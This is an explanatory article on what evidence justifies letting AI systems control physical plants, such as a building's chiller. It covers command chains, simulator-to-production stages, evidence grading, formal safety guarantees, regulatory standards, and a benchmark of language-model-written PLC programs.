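# Evidence standards for AI control of physical systems, and why simulation results do not prove production control

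## How an AI command reaches a machine, and what it means to say the AI is in control

AI control of physical systems is the use of artificial intelligence to decide what working equipment does, such as how far a valve opens, how cold a building's cooling water should be, or where a robot arm moves next. The AI may be a neural network trained for one task or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which receives measurements as text and returns a command as text. Developers usually test such a system first on a simulator, a software model that responds to commands in the equipment's place, because mistakes there don't damage equipment. Most of the evidence that AI controls equipment well comes from simulator tests. How far that evidence justifies trusting the system with a real machine depends on what lies between the AI's output and the machine.

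### From the AI's output to the plant and back

In control engineering, the plant is the equipment being controlled and the process it carries out. A controller is whatever turns measurements into commands. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic arrangement. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller. The controller compares it with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, which changes the plant. The loop is closed if the changed plant determines the next measurement and command. In an open loop, the output follows established settings.

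Large installations arrange these loops in levels. A supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers and collects data from them. Depending on the level, a loop repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. The field controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its stored program and switches its outputs in a fixed repeating cycle.

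In an office building's cooling plant, a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) cools water to 7 °C. Pumps send the water to coils around the building, and fans blow air across the coils into the rooms. An AI system reads the plant's measurements and the weather forecast, then proposes raising the chilled-water setpoint from 7 °C to 9 °C. The proposal seems sensible because a chiller uses less electricity when it doesn't have to make the water so cold. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, estimates in its training material for building operators, *Large Commercial Buildings* (2012), that chiller efficiency improves by about 2% for each degree Fahrenheit the setpoint is raised. An increase of 2 °C (3.6 °F) might therefore improve efficiency by about 7%.

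The command starts as text. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) describes a building ventilation experiment in which a language model writes its action in a fixed data format. A parser checks the fields and the actuator limits, and the action then goes to an emulator, not a real building. In the cooling plant, a value that passed such a check would go to the building management system, the software operators use to run the building. That software writes the new setpoint over the building's network to the PLC or to the chiller's own controller. Because the water is colder than the new setpoint, the controller reduces the compressor's output, and the water warms over the following minutes. Temperature sensors send the new readings to the controller, which reduces the compressor's output again, and to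 the building management system, which supplies the AI's next input.

Two closed loops are now running. The fast loop holds the water at the setpoint without involving the AI. In the slow loop, the AI adjusts the setpoint. Saying that an AI "runs" this plant therefore means that it occasionally changes one number while a conventional controller does the second-by-second work. This is a narrower role than "runs" suggests, though it may still be worth a good deal of money.

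### Where AI sits in the chain

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI-written programs for robots by their distance from the actuator, and the same sorting works for industrial equipment generally. AI today writes control code, chooses setpoints, or drives actuators directly.

When AI writes control code, it finishes before the plant starts. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the Eigen Engineering Agent generates PLC code, creates test routines and fixes compile errors, and engineers review the output. Siemens launched the agent in April 2026, as Elektroniknet's *AI agent for industrial automation with two new functions* reports, and in November extended it to a control system used in chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants. The finished program is what needs evidence, and engineers can freeze it, read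 it and test it against as many input sequences as they can think of, including faults. Compiling without errors is weak evidence that a program works. Li and colleagues cite a system that wrote planning problems for robots with correct syntax at least 99% of the time, but in its hardest domain, only 58% of those problems led to a plan that a symbolic checker accepted.

An AI that chooses setpoints keeps acting for as long as the plant runs. Its errors usually develop slowly, and the lower-level controller still enforces its own limits. It is hard to tell whether the plant performed better than it would have without the AI, because the weather and the load change along with the setpoint. Measuring the AI's effect therefore requires long comparisons.

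When an AI controls actuators directly, there is no conventional control loop underneath to absorb a bad output. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), language-model agents set the heater power on a small laboratory rig to hold the average temperature of two heaters steady while a constant cooling disturbance acted on one of them. A validation agent assessed whether each action brought the temperature closer to the setpoint, and the system queried the model again when a value was invalid. Some robots go further, using a single neural network to map camera images and an instruction directly to movements. Evidence for direct control includes timing, because many machines, unlike a heater, cannot wait for a reply from a cloud server. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that a correct decision can still be a failure if it arrives late, and they ask for measurements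 of delays and missed deadlines under realistic processor load.

How common each use is depends on the industry. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, placed language models mostly in business networks and smaller predictive models nearer the equipment. The agencies advised caution with any AI that influences control directly, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. However, *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes research projects that use language models at every level, from choosing individual control actions to coordinating a production line.

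### Five statements about one command

The statement "The AI raised the setpoint and saved energy" contains at least four claims: the command was issued, the controller accepted it, the equipment moved, and the intended result followed. Readers often infer a fifth, that results stayed acceptable over months of varied conditions. Any of these can be true while the next is false.

The command was *issued* if the AI system, or a person who approved its proposal, sent a request to write 9 °C. A time-stamped entry in the sender's log shows that the request was sent, but not that it arrived.

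A device may accept a command without acting on it. Many buildings use a network protocol called BACnet, in which a device answers a write request with an acknowledgment or an error, for instance because the value is out of range. As Chipkin's *BACnet WriteProperty Service* explains, a value written to a "commandable" property goes into one of 16 priority slots, and the property uses the value with the highest active priority. A write that names no priority goes to slot 16, the lowest. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* says the scheme exists because a schedule program, a facility manager and a service technician may all try to control the same object. Suppose that the chilled-water setpoint is such a property, and that a technician fixed it at 7 °C last month in slot 8 and forgot to release it. If the AI writes 9 °C without naming a priority, the device acknowledges the write,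 but the setpoint stays at 7 °C.

The chiller's own operating mode can have the same effect. According to the *Priority assignment* section of the chiller manual, a machine set to "Local" or "Remote" does not apply the network's priority value and uses the value its own controller has determined. A separate data point still shows the value in use. Reading back that value is the proper test of the second statement, which is true of the cooling plant when the chiller's controller is working toward 9 °C.

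The equipment *moved* if plant instruments measured a fall in the compressor's output and the water leaving the chiller settling near 9 °C. Even a change in the right direction can make the chiller trip off if it is too fast, so PNNL advises raising the setpoint by only 0.5 °F at a time. At that rate the AI's proposal takes seven or eight steps. The equipment can also move correctly without the command achieving its purpose. Li and colleagues describe a robot benchmark that scores the motion and the outcome of the task separately, because a robot can complete the motion and leave the task undone.

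In the cooling plant, the *intended result* is lower electricity use for the plant as a whole, with the rooms still comfortable. A sound command can fail to achieve this for reasons outside the chiller. Warmer water removes less heat per litre, so the coils need more of it and the pumps work harder. *Chiller System Design and Control*, a design manual, states that in a system with variable pump flow, warmer water typically raises total energy use and can also make the building lose control of humidity. A meter on the chiller alone would not show either effect. PNNL is more optimistic about warmer water, but it also tells operators to bring the setpoint back down gradually if pump speed passes 80%.

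Even readings from a meter on the whole plant need a comparison to show how much a control change saved. In January 2026 วิสัชนาม, งามรุ่งโรจน์ and colleagues, in *A study on the optimization of chilled water setpoints*, raised the setpoint of a real plant in a nine-storey educational building in Thailand from 7.22 °C to 7.77 °C, without using AI. Cooling delivered per unit of electricity rose by 4.25%, and average power fell by 25.37%, from 103.22 kW to 77.03 kW. With the cooling load unchanged, the efficiency gain would have cut power only to about 99 kW. Most of the remaining fall must reflect a smaller cooling load, and the researchers attribute the size of the saving to favourable outdoor conditions. If an AI had made the change, its supporters could have reported a 25% saving from accurate meters and wrongly credited the AI with all of it. The comfort results are easier to accept. Average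 room temperature rose by 0.1 °C, and relative humidity rose from 61.8% to 62.8%, below the 65% limit the researchers used.

Those measurements cover one month. To show that results *stayed acceptable*, they would have to cover the cooling plant's performance through humid weeks, full occupancy, a drifting sensor and a pump out for repair. They would also have to include times when the 9 °C setpoint was too high and the AI lowered it. PNNL treats more than one fully open coil valve as a sign that the setpoint should be lowered, since this suggests that parts of the building are short of cooling. The AI's performance can also deteriorate. CISA lists model drift among the risks, in which a model becomes less accurate as it receives data unlike its training data. Changes to the production process can have the same effect.

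The first four statements concern a single command, while the fifth concerns the system that issues the commands. The fifth is the one that matters for *production control*, which means that an AI system's commands govern working equipment in normal operation, with measured results, over a stated range of conditions called the operating envelope. If operators override an AI's setpoints every humid afternoon, the AI may still be useful, but humid afternoons are outside its operating envelope.

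### From simulator to production control

Developers can take a system through several stages between a first test and production control. Singh and colleagues arrange such stages by the simplifying assumption that each one removes. The table does the same for the cooling plant and adds shadow operation.

| Stage | What happens in the cooling plant | Assumption it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The AI's setpoints go to a software model, which computes the next temperatures | That commands do not affect later measurements, as in a test on a fixed dataset |
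| Digital twin | The model represents this particular plant, and the plant's own data keep it up to date | That a general or outdated model is close enough to this plant |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The real PLC receives the setpoints and controls a simulated chiller | That control hardware and its connections behave ideally |
| Shadow operation | The AI reads live data, but its commands only go into a log while the existing controller or an operator keeps control | That live measurements resemble the modelled ones |
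| Supervised trial | The AI's setpoints reach the chiller while operators watch, ready to take over | That the real plant responds as the model predicts |
| Production control | The AI's setpoints govern the chiller in ordinary service | That the conditions and close attention of a trial will continue |

Singh and colleagues stress that this kind of ordering is not a ranking of quality. Shadow operation, for example, gains real sensors and real weather but loses the closed loop. The water never goes to 9 °C, so nobody learns what would have happened if it had. Strictly, not even the first of the five statements is true, because no command reaches the chiller's controller. In a simulator, all five can be true, but only of a modelled chiller. A hardware-in-the-loop test can show that the real PLC accepts the command, but not how the real compressor would respond. A supervised trial is the first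 of these stages at which the AI's command can change how the working chiller runs and affect the electricity bill. CISA accordingly advises operators to move an AI system into production for further testing only after sufficient testing elsewhere.

Each stage leaves records, and four kinds matter most. Telemetry is the stream of time-stamped measurements and status signals from the working plant, such as water temperatures, pump speeds and power. An approval records that an authorised person let a command, a change or a deployment go ahead. A safety artifact is a document or test record that supports a safety claim. One example is a record of a test showing that an interlock, a protective function separate from the controller, stops the chiller at a set limit. A replay log records inputs, software versions, commands and responses in enough detail for someone to re-run or reconstruct a decision.

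None of these records can substitute for another. An operator's signature under the 9 °C proposal shows that the operator agreed to it, but humidity readings that afternoon may show that the setpoint was unsuitable. The records also have to show who acted. CISA asks for logs that identify the AI separately from ordinary machine and user accounts. Otherwise, an engineer who finds the setpoint at 9 °C six months later may be unable to tell whether the AI set it.

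## What a simulation result can and cannot establish

Before anyone applies a simulator result to the real plant, the simulator must compute what its developers intended, and the model they intended must match the plant closely enough. Engineers call the first check verification and the second validation.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that the developers built the model they specified. Suppose the specification for a simulated cooling plant sets the heat removed from the water equal to the flow times the temperature drop times the heat capacity of water. If a programmer entered the flow in litres per minute where the equation requires litres per second, verification would catch the mistake without any tests on the real chiller.

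Validation uses measurements from the real plant to check that the model matches it well enough for a stated use. A fully verified model can still fail validation if, for instance, its equations assume clean cooling coils when the real ones are clogged with dust.

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on its stated use. A chiller model that predicts monthly electricity use to within 3% may be good enough for budgeting but useless for predicting whether a sudden setpoint change will trip the machine, because a monthly total doesn't show what happens over a few minutes. Singh and colleagues therefore judge a model's fidelity relative to a specific claim. Realistic camera images in a robot simulator, for example, are not evidence that it computes contact forces realistically.

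Validation also covers only the conditions in which measurements were taken. This is a problem for AI control because a system that optimises setpoints tends to move the plant toward conditions that operators have rarely used, where there is the least data to check the model. Optimising also adds a bias, because the setting with the best simulated score is more likely than the other candidates to owe part of its score to an error in the model.

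Some simulator results are valid even if the plant model is poor. If an AI writes a setpoint of 90 °C instead of 9.0 °C, or stops responding when a sensor reading is missing, the fault is in the AI, and a crude simulator will expose it. But a simulated energy saving of 12% is only as accurate as the model of the chiller, pumps and coils that produced it. Simulators are therefore better at finding faults than at showing that there are none.

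### Stating what a test supports

Singh and colleagues propose a standard sentence for reporting results. The writer names the test environment, states the assumptions, interventions and measurement procedures, and reports that the system has a certain property over a set of scenarios, with a stated uncertainty. The sentence ends with the deployment claim that the result "supports, but does not by itself prove". Singh and colleagues call the test environment a sandbox, and they use the term for physical testbeds and supervised trials as well as simulators.

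For the cooling plant, with invented numbers, the sentence might read: "The AI kept the rooms below 65% humidity on 490 of 500 simulated summer days, give or take 6 days between repeated runs, in a simulator that was calibrated on last summer's data, computed humidity every minute, reset after each simulated day, and assumed accurate sensors and pumps that respond at once." This result supports the claim that the AI can set the chilled-water temperature in this building in summer.

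A reviewer can now question each part, such as whether last summer was unusually dry or how long the pumps really take to respond. The short version, "the AI kept humidity in range 98% of the time", leaves out the details that raise these questions. According to Singh and colleagues, the danger lies in unstated assumptions, because readers fill in the most favourable ones.

### The weakest-link rule

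A deployment claim usually depends on several kinds of evidence at once, and a reviewer has to combine them somehow. Singh and colleagues list fifteen dimensions of evidence, such as timing, reproducibility and the realism of the actuators, and grade each as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. For a deployment claim D, they pick out the dimensions whose failure would be enough to invalidate the claim, and call this set Rel(D). If e(d) is the grade on dimension d, the strength of the evidence for the claim is

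E(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

A claim gets the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs, so better evidence on a dimension that already has a higher grade does not raise the claim's grade. Evidence too unclear to grade counts as Absent. The same rule applies to a sequence of tests. If the link between a hardware-in-the-loop test and the field is Weak, a claim about the field is at best Weak, however good the earlier results were.

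Their first worked case is a claim about self-driving software. A planning system succeeds in a high share of scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and someone concludes that it is ready for safe city driving within its intended conditions. Singh and colleagues grade the evidence like this:

| Dimension | Grade | Reason | Named as necessary for the deployment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
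| Controllability | Strong | Testers can script traffic, weather and other road users | No |
| Reproducibility | Moderate | Runs can be replayed, but changes in software versions and assets threaten exact repeats | No |
| Fidelity | Moderate | Sensors and traffic are partly realistic, without calibration against field recordings | Yes |
| Timing | Weak | The simulator does not run in real time, so missed deadlines do not show up | Yes |
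| Transfer to the real world | Weak | Nobody has correlated the results with results on roads | Yes |

The lowest grade in the "Yes" rows is Weak, so the deployment claim is Weak. Running ten times as many simulated scenarios would not change the grade, because it would not measure how simulated driving compares with real driving.

Using the same grades, Singh and colleagues rate a more modest claim as Strong: that CARLA can show whether a new version of the software does worse in the simulator than the old one. They base this rating on controllability. But comparing versions surely also requires repeatable runs, and they grade reproducibility only Moderate. If reproducibility belongs in Rel(D), their rule lowers the rating to Moderate. Nearly all the judgement in applying the rule lies in choosing which properties to include in Rel(D).

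Where a standard governs the claim, Singh and colleagues take the necessary dimensions from that standard. The automotive safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 make fidelity, scenario coverage and transfer necessary for a road-vehicle claim. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 makes realistic networks and simulated attacks necessary for a claim about industrial control. The standards rarely match the fifteen dimensions exactly, so someone must still argue for the mapping in each case. Where no standard applies, Singh and colleagues concede that the verdict is more open to dispute.

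Their second case shows that more realism does not always fix weak evidence. SWaT is a working six-stage water-treatment testbed with real PLCs, sensors and actuators. Researchers have attacked it deliberately and recorded what happened. Suppose a detector flags most of those attacks, and its developer claims it will protect a real water-treatment plant. The evidence is Strong on six dimensions, including the realism of the network and the physical consequences of the attacks, and Moderate on the realism of the plant. The claim is still rated Weak because the detector has been tested against only one fixed set of attacks on one plant. A more realistic testbed would not fix this, so the developer needs to test the detector against new attacks and on a second plant.

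There is a respectable argument against reducing these scores to one grade, because taking the minimum discards a lot of information. A simulator with one Weak dimension and fourteen Strong ones gets the same grade as one that is Weak throughout, although the first may be one experiment away from supporting the claim. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Steve Blattnig and others, in a 2008 paper from NASA's technical archive, considered a single grade for simulation credibility and decided to keep the scores separate. Singh and colleagues reply that they are asking a narrower question about how strong a claim the evidence allows. They also argue that if the report leaves the scores separate, readers will combine them anyway, generously and without saying so.

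Both sides are right, because engineers deciding what to test next need the separate grades, while a manager deciding whether to connect the AI to a chiller needs the limit. Publishing both has no downside. Both warrant caution because Singh and colleagues assigned the grades themselves, using their own criteria and no independent panel.

### Bounding the gap with mathematics

Grades are coarse, and a control engineer would prefer a number for the largest possible gap between the model's prediction and the real machine's behavior. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) describes a way to compute a bound on this gap for every condition in a chosen range, including untested ones.

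They begin with two models of the same machine. The first is a simple set of equations, f, of the kind engineers use to design controllers. The second, written f̂, is a detailed simulator whose internal equations they treat as unknown. Given the machine's present state x (such as its position) and a command u, each model produces the state one time step later. The simulation gap function γ is an upper limit on the disagreement:

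|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u), for every state x and command u in the range.

There are infinitely many states and commands, so researchers cannot measure the gap at all of them. Instead, they sample states and commands on a grid fine enough that every state lies within a distance ε_x of a sampled state and every command within ε_u of a sampled command. They run both models at each sample and record the difference. They then train a neural network whose output is as small as possible while being at least as large as the recorded difference at every sample.

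Between the samples, the guarantee comes from an assumption called Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity can change as its inputs change. If the gap rises by at most L_x per unit of state and L_u per unit of command, then it cannot rise far on the way from a sample to a nearby point. The network's own output also has a limited slope, L_1, so it cannot fall far over the same distance. Adding up the worst cases gives a safety margin:

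margin = L_1 √(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_x ε_x + L_u ε_u.

The network's output plus this margin bounds the gap everywhere in the range. A designer can then treat the gap as a disturbance of limited size and use established methods to build a controller that works under any disturbance up to that size.

In one case study, the simple model describes a wheeled robot that can drive in any direction on a square 3 units wide, at up to 1 unit per second along each axis. The time step is 0.3 seconds, so the modeled robot moves at most 0.3 units along an axis in one step. At the sample points, the network's bound on the gap is at most 0.11 along one axis and 0.08 along the other. The published values (ε_x = 0.01, ε_u = 0.014, L_1 = 10, and L_x and L_u both close to 1) give a margin of about 0.20, so the margin alone is two-thirds of the robot's longest possible move along an axis. The guarantee is valid for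 the untested points, but it is loose, and a controller that has to allow for it will be cautious. A finer grid would tighten the guarantee but would require more data, and this small example already took about a day and a half of computing.

The number of samples required grows quickly with the size of the system. With ten grid values for each of 20 variables, a modest description of a cooling plant would require 10²⁰ samples. The continuity assumption is also strong for machinery, because a tiny difference in the starting state can produce a large difference one step later when a gripper touches an object, a relay switches or a sticking valve comes loose. Because the detailed simulator is a black box, Sangeerth and Jagtap propose to estimate the gap's rate of change from a finite number of samples. If that estimate is too low, the bound may also be too low.

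The largest limitation is that no physical robot supplied reference data. The detailed models were Gazebo and PyBullet, two widely used robot simulators. The result therefore bounds the distance between a simple model and a more detailed one, but does not measure the distance between the detailed model and a real robot, which is what "Sim2Real gap" in the title usually means. The same method could in principle take samples from hardware, but someone would have to put the machine into each sampled state, including the dangerous ones. The equations also assume that the same state and command always lead to the same next state, which is not true of real machines because of noise and wear. Experiments that pair a simulator with hardware usually use a less ambitious measure, the correlation between the two sets of results.

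### Proofs about a model of the world

A more ambitious programme starts from the safety property and works back to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems in critical roles should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce it:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
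- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure.

The world model is needed because a proof about the AI alone can only relate its inputs to its outputs. For the cooling plant, such a proof could establish that the AI never writes a setpoint above 10 °C, but not that the rooms stay below 65% humidity, since humidity depends on coils, fans, weather and people.

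Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Cause-and-effect models fully audited by human experts are at level 3, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law are at level 4. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its machinery and a looser one of the people around it. Engineers have already written adequate models by hand for some aircraft and vehicle controllers that operate in known or controllable surroundings.

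The obvious objection is that a proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Another critic points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a proof that the onboard software was free of certain design errors, but no proof about the landing, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

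Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the idea, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model need not be exact as long as it is sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Engineers call a model a sound over-approximation if it allows for everything the real system might do, and some things it never would. A proof that covers all of that model's possibilities also covers the real ones.

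A cautious model is a good answer to the demand for perfect models, and it suits industrial plants better than most settings because their physics is well understood and their operating envelope can be narrow. But caution can limit what the model proves. A cautious model of the cooling plant might state only that the water leaves the chiller at between 4 °C and 12 °C. That is enough to prove that the water will not freeze, but not that the rooms stay dry, because at 12 °C they might not. Narrowing the range to 8–10 °C might make the humidity proof possible, but the narrower range would then have to be validated with plant data.

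Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose that an AI chooses a setpoint every 15 minutes and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guaranteed probability of safety is about 75% over a 30-day month (2,880 steps) and about 3% over a year (35,040 steps). These figures are lower bounds, because the plant may well stay safe when the model is wrong. Still, 3% is too low to be useful, and a useful guarantee for a year of service would need a much smaller ε. The formula cannot be used to establish ε, which again depends on comparing the model with the plant.

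One way to shorten n is to prove less. Ammann describes a system with two controllers, where the verifier has to show only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety over the next few steps. A monitor compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions, and the system switches to the backup when they diverge. This looks like the most practical part of the proposal for working plants, because the long-term claim then depends mainly on the backup, which can be conventional and well tested. However, the monitor becomes critical, and Singh and colleagues warn that it may be correct for the wrong model or react too late to be useful. It also needs a sensor that measures whatever goes wrong.

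Ammann and her co-authors also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but the assumptions differ in kind. A long trial on the actual chiller assumes only that future conditions will resemble those of the trial, and requires no theory of how moisture moves through the building. A proof can cover conditions that did not occur in the trial, provided that the theory is right. Neither assumption is safe to rely on alone when an AI will push a plant into unfamiliar conditions.

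*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research direction and describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the main test of the idea on physical systems. ARIA announced a change of direction for the programme in November 2025, in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, will not go ahead. Projects from the first round continue to their planned end.

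ARIA says it made the change because general AI advanced faster than it had expected and cybersecurity is the more urgent use. The change therefore does not show that the method fails on physical plants, but it will delay the evidence. The programme runs until the end of 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, puts cybersecurity first and leaves energy, transport and industrial processes until the tools mature. Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the proving. As they do, she writes, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check carefully. Automating the proofs will not reduce the work of testing whether a chiller behaves as its model predicts.

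### When authorities accept simulation as evidence

Some authorities still have to base decisions on simulations because the real test is too dangerous or expensive. Their rules are mostly about how to judge the model.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) is the third version of a standard that the agency began after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Projects may adapt its 43 requirements with formal approval from NASA's technical authority. One step is to assess how critical the simulation is, based on the consequences of the decision and how much the model influences it. By that logic, a chiller model that helps an engineer choose which setpoint to try next needs less supporting evidence than one that is the sole reason for letting an AI run the plant unattended.

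The 2024 version of NASA's standard, NASA-STD-7009B, splits the former credibility assessment in two. The first part rates the model itself on factors that include the origin of its data, verification, validation and technical review. The second rates a particular set of results on factors such as the quality of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty and whether the model is suitable for this use. A good model applied outside its range can therefore score well on the first part and badly on the second. NASA displays the factors side by side in bar and radar charts. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software-assurance company Validas, the ratings run from level 0, for insufficient evidence, to level 4. Level 4 on validation requires all of the model's outputs to compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. Few simulators of a factory or a large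 building are likely to meet that requirement.

NASA's standard sets no universal pass mark. Each project defines its own acceptance criteria, and the technical authority approves them. In February, NASA (2026) approved a new handbook for applying the standard, with added guidance on AI models.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes V&V 40, a standard for medical device modeling. The developer first states the question the model will help answer and the model's role in answering it. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Singh and colleagues cite the 2018 edition from ASME's page, accessed in May 2026. The standard does not cover industrial plants, but its reasoning is not specific to medicine.

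EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows a manufacturer to use simulation in its evidence if the "virtual toolchain", meaning all the models and simulators behind the result, passes a credibility assessment. The assessment covers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems use the same five criteria. Manufacturers have to validate the toolchain against physical tests, so simulation can extend real driving tests but cannot replace them.

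Industrial users have less guidance. Singh and colleagues reviewed the main process, safety, security and AI standards, though not these two sets of driving rules, and found none that prescribes a standard package of evidence for transfer from simulator to reality. They suggest that such a package might contain matched recordings from the simulator, the hardware test and the field, along with the errors that remain after calibration and the uncertainty in each comparison. Until a standard requires this evidence, a cooling plant owner who receives only a supplier's simulated savings will have to request each item specifically.

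## Tests of AI control programs run entirely in simulators

AI-written PLC programs are well suited to simulator tests because a computer can run the finished program much as a PLC would, so only the machinery has to be simulated. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from six language models this way.

### A simulated plant that responds in every PLC cycle

PLCWorld contains 100 tasks. Half involve moving devices into position, and half involve picking up, carrying and handing over workpieces. An easy task involves a single function, such as pushing one product out of a pocket and retracting the pusher. A medium task links several functions of one job. In a hard task, independent jobs share equipment, as when assembly, inspection and rework all use one turning table. Kim and colleagues drew the control problems from 2,201 industrial PLC programs and related engineering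 files, and built new, fictional plants around them. Each task runs under several conditions, with different starting positions and device response times, for example, giving 473 combinations of task and condition.

The language model receives a written specification that lists the input and output signals, the meaning of each sensor, the range of response times for each device, the conditions for completion and the forbidden actions. The model then writes a program in Structured Text, a standard programming language for PLCs. After each PLC cycle, the simulator uses the program's outputs to advance the plant by one cycle. The next sensor readings come from the plant's new state, not from a recording, so the grip sensor switches on only if the gripper closes.

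Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. In one of their tasks, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, and the PLC completes a cycle every 0.01 seconds. If the program waits for 15 cycles, or 0.15 seconds, a gripper that closes in 0.12 seconds is holding the workpiece when the lift starts, but one that takes 0.19 seconds is still closing, so the workpiece stays behind. The program sends the same commands in the same order both times, so a test that checked only its outputs would pass it. A better program waits until the sensor reports a grip.

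PLCWorld scores each case separately for task success and safety. The task succeeds if the plant reaches its goal by the deadline and completes all required steps in order. A safety violation occurs if the program breaks any listed safety rule, for instance by sending conflicting commands or running a device without its interlock, even if the plant recovers. The scores are separate because a program can complete the task after making a forbidden movement, or fail it without a safety violation by keeping the plant still.

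A further measure, the Execution Gap, shows how much an earlier check missed. Let A be the cases whose programs passed that check, F the cases in which the task failed, and W the cases with an observed safety violation. Then

Execution Gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| / |A|.

This is the share of approved cases that failed or broke a safety rule in the simulated plant. A case that did both counts once.

### How the programs performed

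OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, each in a single attempt without tools or feedback, which gave 1,419 cases. It succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, 84% of the medium ones and 24.5% of the hard ones. The main upstream check parses the program and confirms that it declares and uses its inputs and outputs correctly. The programs passed this check in 1,393 cases, which turned out as follows:

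| | No safety violation observed | Safety violation observed |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 873 | 16 |
| Task failed | 289 | 215 |

The three bad outcomes total 520 cases, so the Execution Gap is 37%. Anyone who counted only finished jobs would see no problem with the 16 successes that involved a violation.

Comparing models by this gap alone can be misleading. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a smaller gap than GPT-5.5, at 31%, but the upstream check had already rejected the programs for about 18% of its cases, and its overall success rate was slightly lower, at 61% against 63%. Poor coordination between jobs may not fully explain the fall in success on hard tasks, because the hard positioning tasks also have 128 signals on average, compared with nine for the easy ones. Models newer than GPT-5.5 have since appeared, so these scores will become outdated, but anyone can run the same test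 on a new model.

The upstream check is light, so Kim and colleagues also tested four published workflows that compile the program or check it in other ways and send errors back to the model for repair. They had to adapt the workflows to PLCWorld, and they used GPT-5.5 to write the code in all of them. None was reliably better than a single attempt by GPT-5.5. A compiler has no information about physical timing, such as how long a gripper takes to close. In one workflow, AutoPLC, a commercial compiler accepted the programs for 94 of the 100 tasks, but 179 of the 452 cases for those programs (40%) still failed or broke a safety rule.

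### Checks that share the program's mistake

Agents4PLC, another of the four workflows, uses formal verification. Language-model agents write the program and, separately, a list of properties that it must satisfy. Software called a model checker then searches the program's possible states for violations of those properties. In PLCWorld, programs for only 11 tasks satisfied all their properties, and the checker ran out of time on 69 others. The 11 verified programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no observed violations, though their tasks may have been easier than the rest.

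All three failures came from one program, which had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. In the specification, input X22 confirms that the receiver has received the piece. The program instead treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready, and would not open the gripper until X22 switched on. The properties had the same error, since they required X22 to be on before the gripper opened. The model checker found no conflict between the program and the properties. It had no model of the plant and let the inputs take any value, so X22 could switch on by itself. In the simulated plant, X22 could switch on only after the release, so the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 cycles under every condition.

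Agents4PLC derives its properties from the task requirements without looking at the code, but GPT-5.5 wrote both the properties and the code, and it misread the same sentence both times. An independent check needs a different source of understanding, such as a plant model, another engineer or the machine itself. Ordinary tests have the same weakness. In their survey of AI-written programs for the physical world, Li and colleagues report that model-written test cases for control software often contain wrong expected results, even when the tests exercise most of the code.

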